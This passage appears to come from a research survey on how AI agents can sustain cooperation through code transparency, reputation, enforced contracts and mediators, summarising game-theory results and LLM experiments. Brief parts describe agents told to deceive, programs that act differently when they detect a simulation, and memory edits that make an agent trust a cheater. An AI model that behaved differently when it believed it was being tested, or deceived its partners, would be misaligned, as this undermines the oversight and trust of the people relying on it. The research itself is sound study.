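He cannot do better by defecting only some of the time. In the cap game, a player's average payoff is 1, plus twice the chance that the other cooperates, minus the chance that the player does. If Bill's program cooperates with probability c, Rose's cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)c, and his average works out at

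1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)c.

When e is below 1/2, this rises with c, so full cooperation is best. The calculation assumes that Bill's program cannot distinguish a simulation from the real game, which is true because it receives the same input in both. The limit on e depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a larger gain from mutual cooperation, so e can be as high as 2/3. Rose would normally choose a much lower value, since a high one lets defectors gain more, but a very low one makes the chains long, and they then take a lot of computation to run.

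With three players the method stops working. Each program has two others to simulate, so each call leads on average to 2(1 − e) further calls. For small e that is more than one, and the calls multiply instead of dying out. Simulating one opponent at random stops the growth but can leave a program without the information it needs to punish the right player. If it finds that the second player defects, that player may only be responding to a defection by the third. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines the number of levels of simulation, and each simulated program receives a shortened list, so each level is closer to the end than the one before.

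Independent developers might well choose different methods, so it matters whether the methods work together. Oesterheld proved that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. Both also cooperate with PrudentBot if PrudentBot tolerates the simulating program's small chance of cooperating with a defector. The program that cooperates only with exact copies defects against all three. FairBot and PrudentBot defect against it too, and the simulating program does so with probability 1 − e.

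### What the folk theorem guarantees

Tennenholtz also proved that some program equilibrium produces any given set of average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the amount that the others could hold them down to. Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems.

The proof extends the idea of comparing texts. Everyone submits the same program, which lists the part each player should play and a punishment for each player in case they deviate. If all the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player's text differs, the others switch to the strategies that keep that player's payoff as low as possible. Cooper and colleagues showed that programs that simulate each other can achieve almost the same range of outcomes if they share a source of random numbers, but not without one.

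In the cap game, Rose and Bill can each hold the other down to 1 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation and many other outcomes. In an example that Oesterheld gave Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 1.2 on average and the second 2.4. The first player has no better option, because submitting any other program would bring permanent defection and a payoff of at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because if Rose's program defects whatever it reads, Bill can do no better than defect too.

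So the theorem shows that good outcomes are possible, not that players will reach them. It also measures outcomes against the level to which others can hold a player down, which may be far below the no-interaction baseline. Hume's robber could easily write a program that exploits the difference. A later section on how to divide gains covers proposals for choosing among equilibria, including safe Pareto improvements (changes to how the agents play that leave no party worse off).

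### Language models that write the programs

For decades people wrote these programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead had them written by large language models, the systems behind most current AI agents. They first tested whether models could understand other programs' strategies by collecting 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

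The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it must have been following the logic rather than recognising familiar labels. A weaker model, Mistral Small, scored 40% on the original code when it answered directly and 80% when it reasoned step by step. Newer models may well do better. But the test covers only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, and an agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to know how the program will treat the agent itself.

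In the next experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents in a pair submitted a program, the programs played ten rounds, and the agents could then read each other's code and write a new version. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played the Coin Game, in which two players on a grid gain a point for each coin of their own colour and lose two whenever the other player takes one.

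All three types generally earned most when they played against the cooperative agents. The others exploited these agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate what would happen in a population where successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could come to dominate, depending on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both.

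These results are encouraging about the models' skill, but they are weak evidence that reading code sustained cooperation. The programs analysed their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Ten rounds of play already give both sides a chance to retaliate, so this kind of program doesn't need access to the other's code.

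### Partial transparency

Real agents will usually know something about each other without being able to read everything. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied how much they need to know. It used eight programs, including unconditional cooperators and defectors, a FairBot with a limited search, and several programs that simulate the other player. Two cooperating programs got 2 each, and two defecting programs got 0 each. When only one defected, it got 3 and the cooperator got −1.

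When the programs could read each other completely, the equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperated and each got 2. In the second, they chose their programs at random, both cooperated with probability 11/18, and each averaged 1.5. In the third, they always defected and got 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, the players chose FairBot with probability at least 1/9. Despite the worse equilibria, every population ended up cooperating fully in simulations where more successful programs spread. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of runs ended in full cooperation.

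The researchers then replaced the other program's text with a signal that listed the probability of facing each of the eight programs. A program cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with was high enough. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removed, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of at least 0.8 and the signals reflected behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a probability of only 0.5 needed a transparency of 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals reflected similarity of code, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

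The exact thresholds apply only to this small set of programs. Identifying one of eight known programs is much easier than identifying an agent that could have been built in any number of ways. A program that acts on probabilities can also mistake a defector for a cooperator and be exploited, which never happens to a FairBot with full access. Still, the abrupt change suggests that a modest loss of transparency could sometimes end cooperation altogether.

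Duclaux and colleagues also formalized the theory in about 159,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Language-model agents wrote most of this code, but Lean checks each proof regardless of who wrote it. A few match-ups depend on an open question about the lengths of proofs, and for these the team proved what would follow from either answer. When they reversed the answer they had assumed, 95.9% of the populations of eight programs still reached full cooperation.

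One of their proofs shows that FairBot defects against the trusting program described earlier, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs turns each into the other and also exchanges the actions they take, so the two must always act differently. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, while the trusting program cooperates. An agent that cooperates when it finds no proof that the other will defect can therefore lose even to FairBot, which never defects against a program that it can prove will cooperate.

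### Neural networks, false disclosure and secrets

A language-model agent's behaviour comes from a neural network with billions of numerical weights, not from a few lines of readable code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one network cannot usefully take another's weights as input. The first network would have to grow to take in the second's weights, and the second would then have to grow to take in the first's. Very different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour, since reordering a network's internal units changes the list of numbers but not what the network does. Cooper and colleagues note that it may also be impossible to prove anything about a large network's output, which is their main reason for preferring simulation. A simulating program only needs a copy of the network that it can run.

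Testing another program in simulation can give misleading results. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that tests its opponent by running it against a harmless stand-in. The opponent can recognize the stand-in, cooperate with it, and then defect in the real game. Oesterheld's program avoids this by supplying its own text instead of a stand-in's, but a network that picks up any sign of being in a simulation could still behave differently there. Limits on computing time can prevent cooperation even between well-meaning agents, since a program that defects when its simulation takes too long may defect against a partner that was ready to cooperate.

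Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code, which language models can read and answer with code of their own. Agents using o4-mini reached the best joint outcome almost immediately in three simple coordination games, but their results fluctuated in a harder food-gathering task. The agents in these experiments had no conflict of interest and so no reason to cheat.

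When agents' interests conflict, an agent has to show that the code it discloses is the code it runs. The hospital could publish a cooperative program and secretly use another. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both sides can always make such a switch unseen, equilibria without randomisation produce only the outcomes of the original game's pure equilibria. In the cap game, that means mutual defection. Inspecting code therefore doesn't help unless something ensures that the agent acts on that code. In Tennenholtz's model, the players give their programs to a shared computer that runs them. This works if both trust whoever controls the computer, but he pointed out that the computer need not have authority to carry out the programs' decisions, so someone still has to hand over the caps. The section on enforced contracts and mediators discusses who could make sure that happens.

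Even honest disclosure can hurt the party that discloses. If the hospital's program contains the highest price it would pay, the manufacturer's agent can read that price and charge it. Oesterheld gave Filan a similar reason why algorithmic trading firms keep their code secret: one firm's gain is usually another's loss, so a firm that revealed its methods would only help its rivals. But one-sided disclosure can also help the party that discloses. If Rose publishes a program that runs Bill's program and copies its move, and Bill then writes his program in reply, his best choice is to cooperate.

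Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a remedy in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023). They extend Oesterheld's simulating program to cases where the parties have private information, making both disclosure and cooperation conditional. The hospital's program might reveal its price limit only to a program that reveals the manufacturer's costs in return and will use both figures to set an agreed price. This protects the hospital from an agent that would take the information and give nothing back. The hospital still needs to verify the other side's code, because the promise not to misuse the price limit is part of that code.

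Agents can also limit the risk by publishing only the rule the other side needs to know. Businesses already do this with conditional commitments, such as a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. The promise is easy to read and reveals little else about the business. But *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites price-matching as a device that can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, so the sellers cooperate at their customers' expense.

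## Repeated dealings, reputation and stable identity

An agent that cannot read another's program may still know how the other has behaved before. If Bill and Rose expect to meet again, each can base later cooperation on what the other does now. This is called direct reciprocity. It doesn't require the disposition that Gauthier defended, since both players keep the agreement only for later gains.

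### How likely must another meeting be?

Suppose Bill and Rose bring new caps to every meeting, and after each meeting they will meet again with probability d. Both cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever.

If Bill always cooperates, he gets 2 at every meeting. Weighting each later meeting by the chance that it takes place, he can expect a total of

2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d).

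If he defects today, he gets 3 now and 1 at every later meeting, which comes to

3 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − d shows that cooperation is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3 − 2d, that is, when

d ≥ 1/2.

If Bill defects, he gains 1 today but loses 1 at each later meeting, so cooperating is at least as good for him only if he expects at least one later meeting on average. Rose's threat to defect is believable because once each expects the other to defect, neither can do better by cooperating. The more Bill could gain by defecting, the more later meetings he must expect. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, for example, d would have to be at least 3/4.

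Repeated dealings fail to sustain cooperation if both players know which meeting will be the last. Neither can be punished later for defecting at that meeting, so both defect. Because they will defect then whatever happens earlier, defecting at the meeting before also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. A short relationship with an unpredictable end can therefore support cooperation where a long one with a known end cannot, at least among players who reason this far ahead.

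Permanent retaliation is also harsh, because a single accident ends cooperation forever. Tit for tat is milder and needs the same d of 1/2 in the cap game. It became famous in 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a tournament in which 14 submitted programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat won, and won again among 62 entries in a second tournament. It never outscores its opponent, but it did well with many different ones. As in Danielson's tournament, the result depended on the other entrants. Axelrod calculated that a rule that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th in the second. Tit for tat also handles accidents badly. If one of two tit for tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting and average 1.5 each instead of 2.

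### Reputation among strangers

The hospital's purchasing agent may deal with hundreds of suppliers, most of them only once. It can still treat each supplier according to how that supplier has treated others, which is called indirect reciprocity.

Researchers usually study it with a donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to give somebody else a larger benefit b. The cap game consists of two such donations, because a player who hands over a cap loses 1 and the other player gains 2. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a version in which the same two players never meet twice. If only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does, self-interested players always defect. If everyone can see everyone's history, cooperation can be an equilibrium as long as players value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one. In the cap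 game, this threshold is again 1/2.

The contents of the record matter too. Suppose it shows only whether each person gave or refused. Bill has cheated three people, so Rose refuses to give him anything. Her record now shows a refusal, just as a cheat's would, and the next stranger may refuse her, so she would have done better to give to Bill.

Some players avoid this problem by giving to everyone. They are called second-order free riders because they benefit when others punish cheats, without punishing anyone themselves. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) point out in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that these players can spread until cheats can exploit them. Danielson made the same complaint about unconditional cooperators.

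The remedy is a record that also takes account of the recipient's standing, so that refusing a known cheat doesn't harm the refuser's own standing. If people have only two standings, good and bad, eight rules of this type can keep cooperation stable, and all eight require people to refuse those in bad standing. But the rules work best when everyone sees the same events. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work from 2018 in which they could lose their stability once observers had different information. Suppose Rose refuses Bill because he cheated, but I missed his offence. Her justified refusal looks like cheating to me, so I refuse her, and people who think well of her then refuse me.

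Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language-model agents would develop such norms unaided. In each of ten generations, twelve agents played twelve rounds of a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that person had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The richer half survived into the next generation, and the new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

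Average wealth, which rises with giving, grew over the generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell slightly with GPT-4o and changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even the Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its wealth in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. This pattern resembles the one in Gauthier's model, where cooperators prosper only if enough others cooperate from the start, but five runs are too few to establish a tipping point. Cooperation grew less when donors could see only the recipient's previous move, so the agents probably made some use of information about how recipients' partners had behaved.

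These agents relied on a record that the experimenters supplied. Zhu and colleagues removed it and instead let each recipient post a public comment on the donor. They tested eight models, four of which they classed as reasoning models. In a game with no fixed end, the reasoning models never cooperated without gossip, but cooperated in 69% to 100% of rounds with it. When the game had a known last round, they mostly defected even with gossip. This is how agents bound by self-interest would behave. GPT-4o Mini seems to have cooperated partly out of habit, since it cooperated 36% of the time in the open-ended game without gossip, where doing so could not benefit the donor.

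Gossip also worked fairly well when some agents lied. The researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still did better than the attackers, because they checked what they read against their own experience. Universal defection is still an equilibrium of this game, as it is of the others.

### Who will do the punishing?

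Refusing to help a cheat saves the refuser money, but other punishments leave the punisher worse off while everyone else benefits from better behaviour. Punishment is therefore itself a social dilemma, which is the general form of the second-order free-rider problem.

In a second experiment, Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend some of their wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and became somewhat richer than before, while Gemini agents used it in 14% and became much poorer. Giving agents the power to punish can do more harm than good if they overuse it.

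Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to punish. The agents foraged for berries on a grid. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps after an agent ate it. From then on, every berry earned that agent 1 point instead of 4. Agents on their own never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. In other runs, the environment marked any agent that ate it, and the others could fire a beam that took 35 points from a marked agent. The agents first learned to hit marked agents and then learned to avoid the berry.

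Agents with an added taboo on a harmless berry, a "silly rule", ate less poison and didn't relapse into punishing the innocent, as some groups with one rule did. The second taboo gave them more practice at enforcement, though it raised the group's total score only in the middle stages of learning. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield, describes an earlier model in which pointless rules that are easy to follow also give members more chances to see whether their group enforces its rules at all.

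But each successful punisher in the berry experiment gained a net 15 points, so no agent had a reason to leave punishment to others. The taboo also kept agents from harming themselves rather than each other. The experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a given rule when they are rewarded for doing so, which is the easier part of the problem.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a built-in motive to enforce norms. Each agent saw every punishment in the group, learned to predict what the group would punish, and received an internal reward for punishing accordingly. In one game, berries grew faster if everybody planted the same colour, but half the agents preferred to eat red and half green. Groups with the built-in motive settled on one colour more often than ordinary learners and earned more, even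 after subtracting losses from punishment. However, enforcement can stabilise a norm that is better than disorder but worse than the alternatives. Some groups settled on blue, although every agent would have done at least as well with red or green.

A developer could install a similar motive in a commercial agent. But the agent's owner would then pay for punishment that mostly benefits other people, and would be better off if other companies' agents did the punishing. The free-rider problem may just move from the agents to the developers.

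### Sharing a lake

Cheats are harder still to punish when many agents share one resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. An agent that overfishes to punish a greedy one also hurts the other three, so the group depends mostly on persuasion.

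Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two other problems with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for twelve months in 53% of runs, and most models never managed it. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33%.

Some of these failures seem to come from poor arithmetic more than greed. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4o again lasted the full year, as did the newer DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. The researchers then added a sentence that gave the sustainable catch and warned what would happen if everyone exceeded it. GPT-4o-mini agents then lasted twelve months in every run, although their incentives had not changed.

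The same team mixed the two models in groups of five. Groups with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent preserved the lake every time. Groups with three DeepSeek-V3 agents succeeded in one run of three, and with only two, the lake was empty after a month. The weaker GPT-4o-mini agents reduced their catches once the others had explained the problem, but when there were too many of them, the explanation came too late to save the lake.

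The problem persists in newer models. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harder version in which an agent starves if its catch and savings fall short of seven units a round. When fish were ample and agents could not make laws, all five agents survived all twelve rounds in 52.5% of runs. This rose to 75% when agents could vote for laws that the software enforced, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed all five, such laws made almost no difference.

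Equality matters too, as Hume would have expected. In a similar four-player game, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found that agents with equal power kept the shared pool nearly full, and that the pool collapsed earlier and more often as power became less equal.

### What a longer memory does

Reciprocity requires agents to remember, or at least look up, what others have done. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether more memory always helps, using seven open models in four social dilemmas. The agents played up to 500 rounds, knew that each round would very probably be followed by another, and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds.

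Most models rarely cooperated when they had no memory of past rounds. Seeing one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, as the theory predicts. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above.

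The contents of the history mattered more than its length. Replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds in one game with invented records of mutual cooperation made all five tested models cooperate much more. An old defection apparently keeps provoking retaliation as long as it is visible, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record. Writing out their reasoning often made agents less forgiving. In the game where the effect was largest, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% of the time when it reasoned first.

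Training can reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all from one game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation in a different game rose from 35% to 100%. However, 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever happens, which would make it easy to exploit. The invented records also suggest that anyone who can edit an agent's memory can make it trust a partner that has cheated it many times.

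### Keeping a name, and having something to lose

A bad record deters an agent from cheating only if the agent cannot leave it behind. Suppose a cheating agent can open a new account after every breach, and strangers trust newcomers. It then gets 3 from each encounter, minus the price of the account, instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. Reputation deters it only if a new account costs more than 1.

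Strangers could instead refuse to cooperate with any account during its first two rounds. A cheat who opens a new account then loses 1 in each of those rounds. If d is the chance that he is still trading a round later, these losses outweigh his gain from cheating when d + d² is greater than 1, which requires d to be above about 0.62. But every honest newcomer must wait too. A deposit that its owner loses only after a breach would burden them less. In the cap game, a deposit of just over 1 is enough if every breach is detected, and just over 2 if half are. However, somebody must hold the deposit and decide who cheated, so this arrangement needs much of what an enforced contract needs.

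Copying creates a problem that human traders don't have. The hospital could run a thousand copies of its purchasing agent. If each copy has its own record, the hospital can let one cheat, keep the money and delete the copy. If all the copies share a record, a single breach puts the business of all thousand at risk, which is a far stronger deterrent than one person's reputation. A shared record is also a reasonable guide to how each copy will behave, since identical programs will probably have the same faults.

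Most proposals for agent identifiers aim to tell copies apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) argues that ordinary user accounts are too coarse because they don't separate the activities of one user's many agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends persistent identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an identifier could also link an agent's dealings with different partners, and link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Such identifiers would help an investigator find the copy that cheated. To deter cheating, though, they must also lead to whoever keeps the proceeds. They must be hard to steal as well, or a thief could exploit someone else's good reputation.

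Resetting and retraining weaken the link between an agent's record and its future conduct. An agent whose operator wipes its memory can still consult a public record of who cheated it. Retraining is harder to deal with, because a supplier's agent might earn a perfect record over a year and then behave differently after an overnight update. If each version gets a new identifier, honest suppliers lose their reputation whenever they improve their software, but if the identifier stays the same, the record may describe a program that is no longer in use.

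Many agents also exist for a single task. An agent that starts in the morning and shuts down at noon has no future business to lose, however well others remember it. Its owner, such as a hospital that will need supplies again next year, usually has future business to protect. Making the owner answer for the agent's breaches helps with several of these problems, because deleting a copy, wiping its memory or retraining it doesn't cancel the owner's debts.

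*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that ties each agent to a legal person who is responsible for it. It also describes a plan, modelled on corporate law, to give companies legal protections if they register their agents. No register this general existed in 2025. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that even credit ratings depend on legally defined identities, which AI agents lacked. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether identity systems for agents would work at scale.

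Liability gives the hospital a reason to choose, test and supervise its agent carefully. It gives the agent a reason to keep agreements only if the agent cares what happens to the hospital, which is doubtful if training has left it with an unintended goal. Some owners can also escape liability by acting through a new company that has no money. Like a new account, such a company is easy to set up, and a deposit paid in advance may be the only money its victims can collect.

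## Enforced contracts and mediators

A deposit is a simple enforced contract. A third party, such as the one who holds the deposit, can help Bill and Rose cooperate in a single encounter even if they know nothing about each other's character, code or past. It can change what each gains by defecting, or make their moves for them.

### Making the defector pay

Suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays 2 to the other. A lone defector still ends up with both caps, worth 3, but pays 2 and is left with 1. The victim has no cap but receives 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

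| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Bill defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Rose does, Bill now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. A smaller payment t would also work as long as it is more than 1. A lone defector then gets 3 − t, less than 2, and someone who cooperates with a defector gets t, more than the 1 she would get by defecting too. A payment of 2 also compensates the victim in full.

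Hobbes's sovereign could produce the same behaviour with a fine, but a fine takes value away from the players, while this payment only moves it between them. If both keep the contract, nobody pays. Both also have reason to sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get 1, and each gains 1 relative to that disagreement point.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that cooperation fails in the prisoner's dilemma if players can only commit to payments separately. Later designs therefore require every player to accept a contract before it takes effect.

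### Letting a mediator move

A mediator offers each player a third option, which is to delegate the decision, and publishes in advance what it will do. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. The mediator does not need to move any money to do this.

| | Rose delegates | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
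| Bill cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating always gives Bill more than cooperating on his own. It also gives him more than defecting if Rose delegates, and the same as defecting if she doesn't, so he risks nothing by delegating. The plan is much like the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, except that both players use a single copy that somebody else runs.

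Mutual defection is still an equilibrium with a mediator. If Rose defects, Bill gets 1 whether he delegates or defects, so he gains nothing by delegating. Once a contract is in force, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, but the players can still fail to sign, because Bill's signature has no effect if Rose is going to refuse.

### Who enforces the agreement?

To enforce the contract, somebody has to find out whether Bill handed over his cap and be able to take 2 from him if he didn't. Money must also be able to make up for the loss, which it may not if Rose's cap belonged to her grandmother.

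The mediator needs control over the caps, or Bill could delegate and then refuse to hand his over. In practice, both players would have to deposit their caps first, and the mediator would have to be unable to depart from its published plan. A trading platform could do this for goods that exist only as entries in its own records, but not for a lorry-load of surgical gloves, which someone has to inspect on arrival.

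Artificial agents do not need to create their own enforcer, as the people in Hobbes's state of war do, because courts and trading platforms already exist. But an enforcer may have its own interests. In *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, Davoust and Rovatsos (2020) discuss a model by the economist Robert Gibbons in which the ruler is another player, whose conduct must also be in equilibrium. They suggest that purely technical mechanisms could enforce short-lived agreements between software agents without a ruler. This is plausible where software can detect the breach, but Bill and Rose must still trust whoever wrote and maintains the mechanism.

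Given an enforcer, contracts can achieve a great deal. Davoust and Rovatsos proved that in any game, a suitable redistribution of the payoffs can lead self-interested players to the outcome with the highest total while leaving none of them worse off than in the original game. In the cap game, their method works as follows:

1. Predict what each player would get without a contract. Both would defect and get 1.
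2. Find the outcome with the highest total. Mutual cooperation yields 4, which is 2 more than mutual defection.
3. Share this surplus equally, so that each player gets 1 + 1 = 2 when both cooperate.
4. Divide the total from every other outcome in the same proportions. Each player then gets 1.5 if one of them defects and 1 if both do.

Each player's payoff now rises and falls with the total, so cooperation is best for Bill whatever Rose does. The method does not always make the best outcome dominant, although Davoust and Rovatsos hold that it does. Suppose two players benefit only if they choose the same standard, and one of the two available standards is better for both. Dividing the total between the players still leaves the worse standard as an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone.

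The theorem also assumes that players can transfer payoffs to one another, as they can money, and that everyone can predict how the original game would go. Players who overestimate what they would get without a contract may demand more than the surplus can cover.

Contracts are much less powerful when the aim is something other than the highest total. Suppose Bill can choose between an outcome that gives him 5 and Rose 1, and one that gives each of them 2. Someone who wants to help the worse-off party will prefer the second. The total is never more than 6, so any contract that gives Rose at least 2 leaves Bill with at most 4, and he won't sign it because he can get 5 without it. Davoust and Rovatsos proved that cases like this exist for every moral aim that sometimes ranks a lower total above a higher one. Voluntary contracts can only share out new gains, because a party that is already doing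 well won't agree to give anything up.

### Six models and four kinds of device

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language-model agents would use these devices. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two). They told each model to maximise its own points.

The agents played four social dilemmas. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the cap game. In the public goods game, three players each decided whether to put 1 unit into a pot, which grew by half and was then shared equally, so each unit returned only 0.5 to the player who contributed it. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers chose prices from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, each seller earned that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earned that price plus 2 and the other earned that price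 minus 2, so each had reason to undercut the other until both reached 2. In the trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided whether to share the proceeds.

The agents played each game in its plain form and with each of four types of mechanism: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Under repetition, they kept the same partner, were told that another round would follow with probability 0.8, and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round. One version showed them the new partner's record, and a fuller version added the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. For mediators and contracts, every agent wrote a proposal, and the group voted on which to use. A contract then took effect only if every player accepted it.

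Every combination of models played three times, and the agents made more than 50,000 decisions in all. In the table, 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The figures for single games are the published payoffs converted to this scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
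| No device | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, the newer models almost always defected. Contracts worked best on average, but their lead over mediators came almost entirely from the public goods game. In that game, a single player who doesn't delegate to the mediator can end cooperation for all three, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was clearly in their interest. In the trust game, repetition, which needs no enforcer, did slightly better than contracts or mediators.

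Because the agents voted on the proposals, one well-designed contract or mediator was often enough for the whole group. But contracts also allowed transfers that made some agents worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Three other models averaged more than the 1.5 points each would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude's results varied widely, so its exact average is unreliable.

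Reputation did badly even though the conditions were, in theory, good enough to support cooperation. The agents seem to have misread the incentive to cooperate. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, and they cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what a self-interested agent would do.

### Why selection raised cooperation

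The averages include many games with partners who played poorly. Tewolde and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned more. They began with equal shares of all six models and, over 1,000 steps, let each model's share grow or shrink according to its average payoff. The models themselves did not learn during this process.

With no device, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, the others exploited it, and it died out. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average rose to 0.99 or more. An agent that defects or refuses to delegate misses the gains from cooperation, so its share falls. The remaining agents then meet cooperative partners more often and do even better. Gauthier claimed this advantage for constrained maximizers, but here it comes from the device and requires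 no special disposition. The calculation was not possible for reputation, because its payoffs did not come from separate match-ups between particular models.

The result shows that cooperation can survive competition among these six models. A developer could still build a seventh that exploits them, perhaps by drafting contracts with hidden disadvantages.

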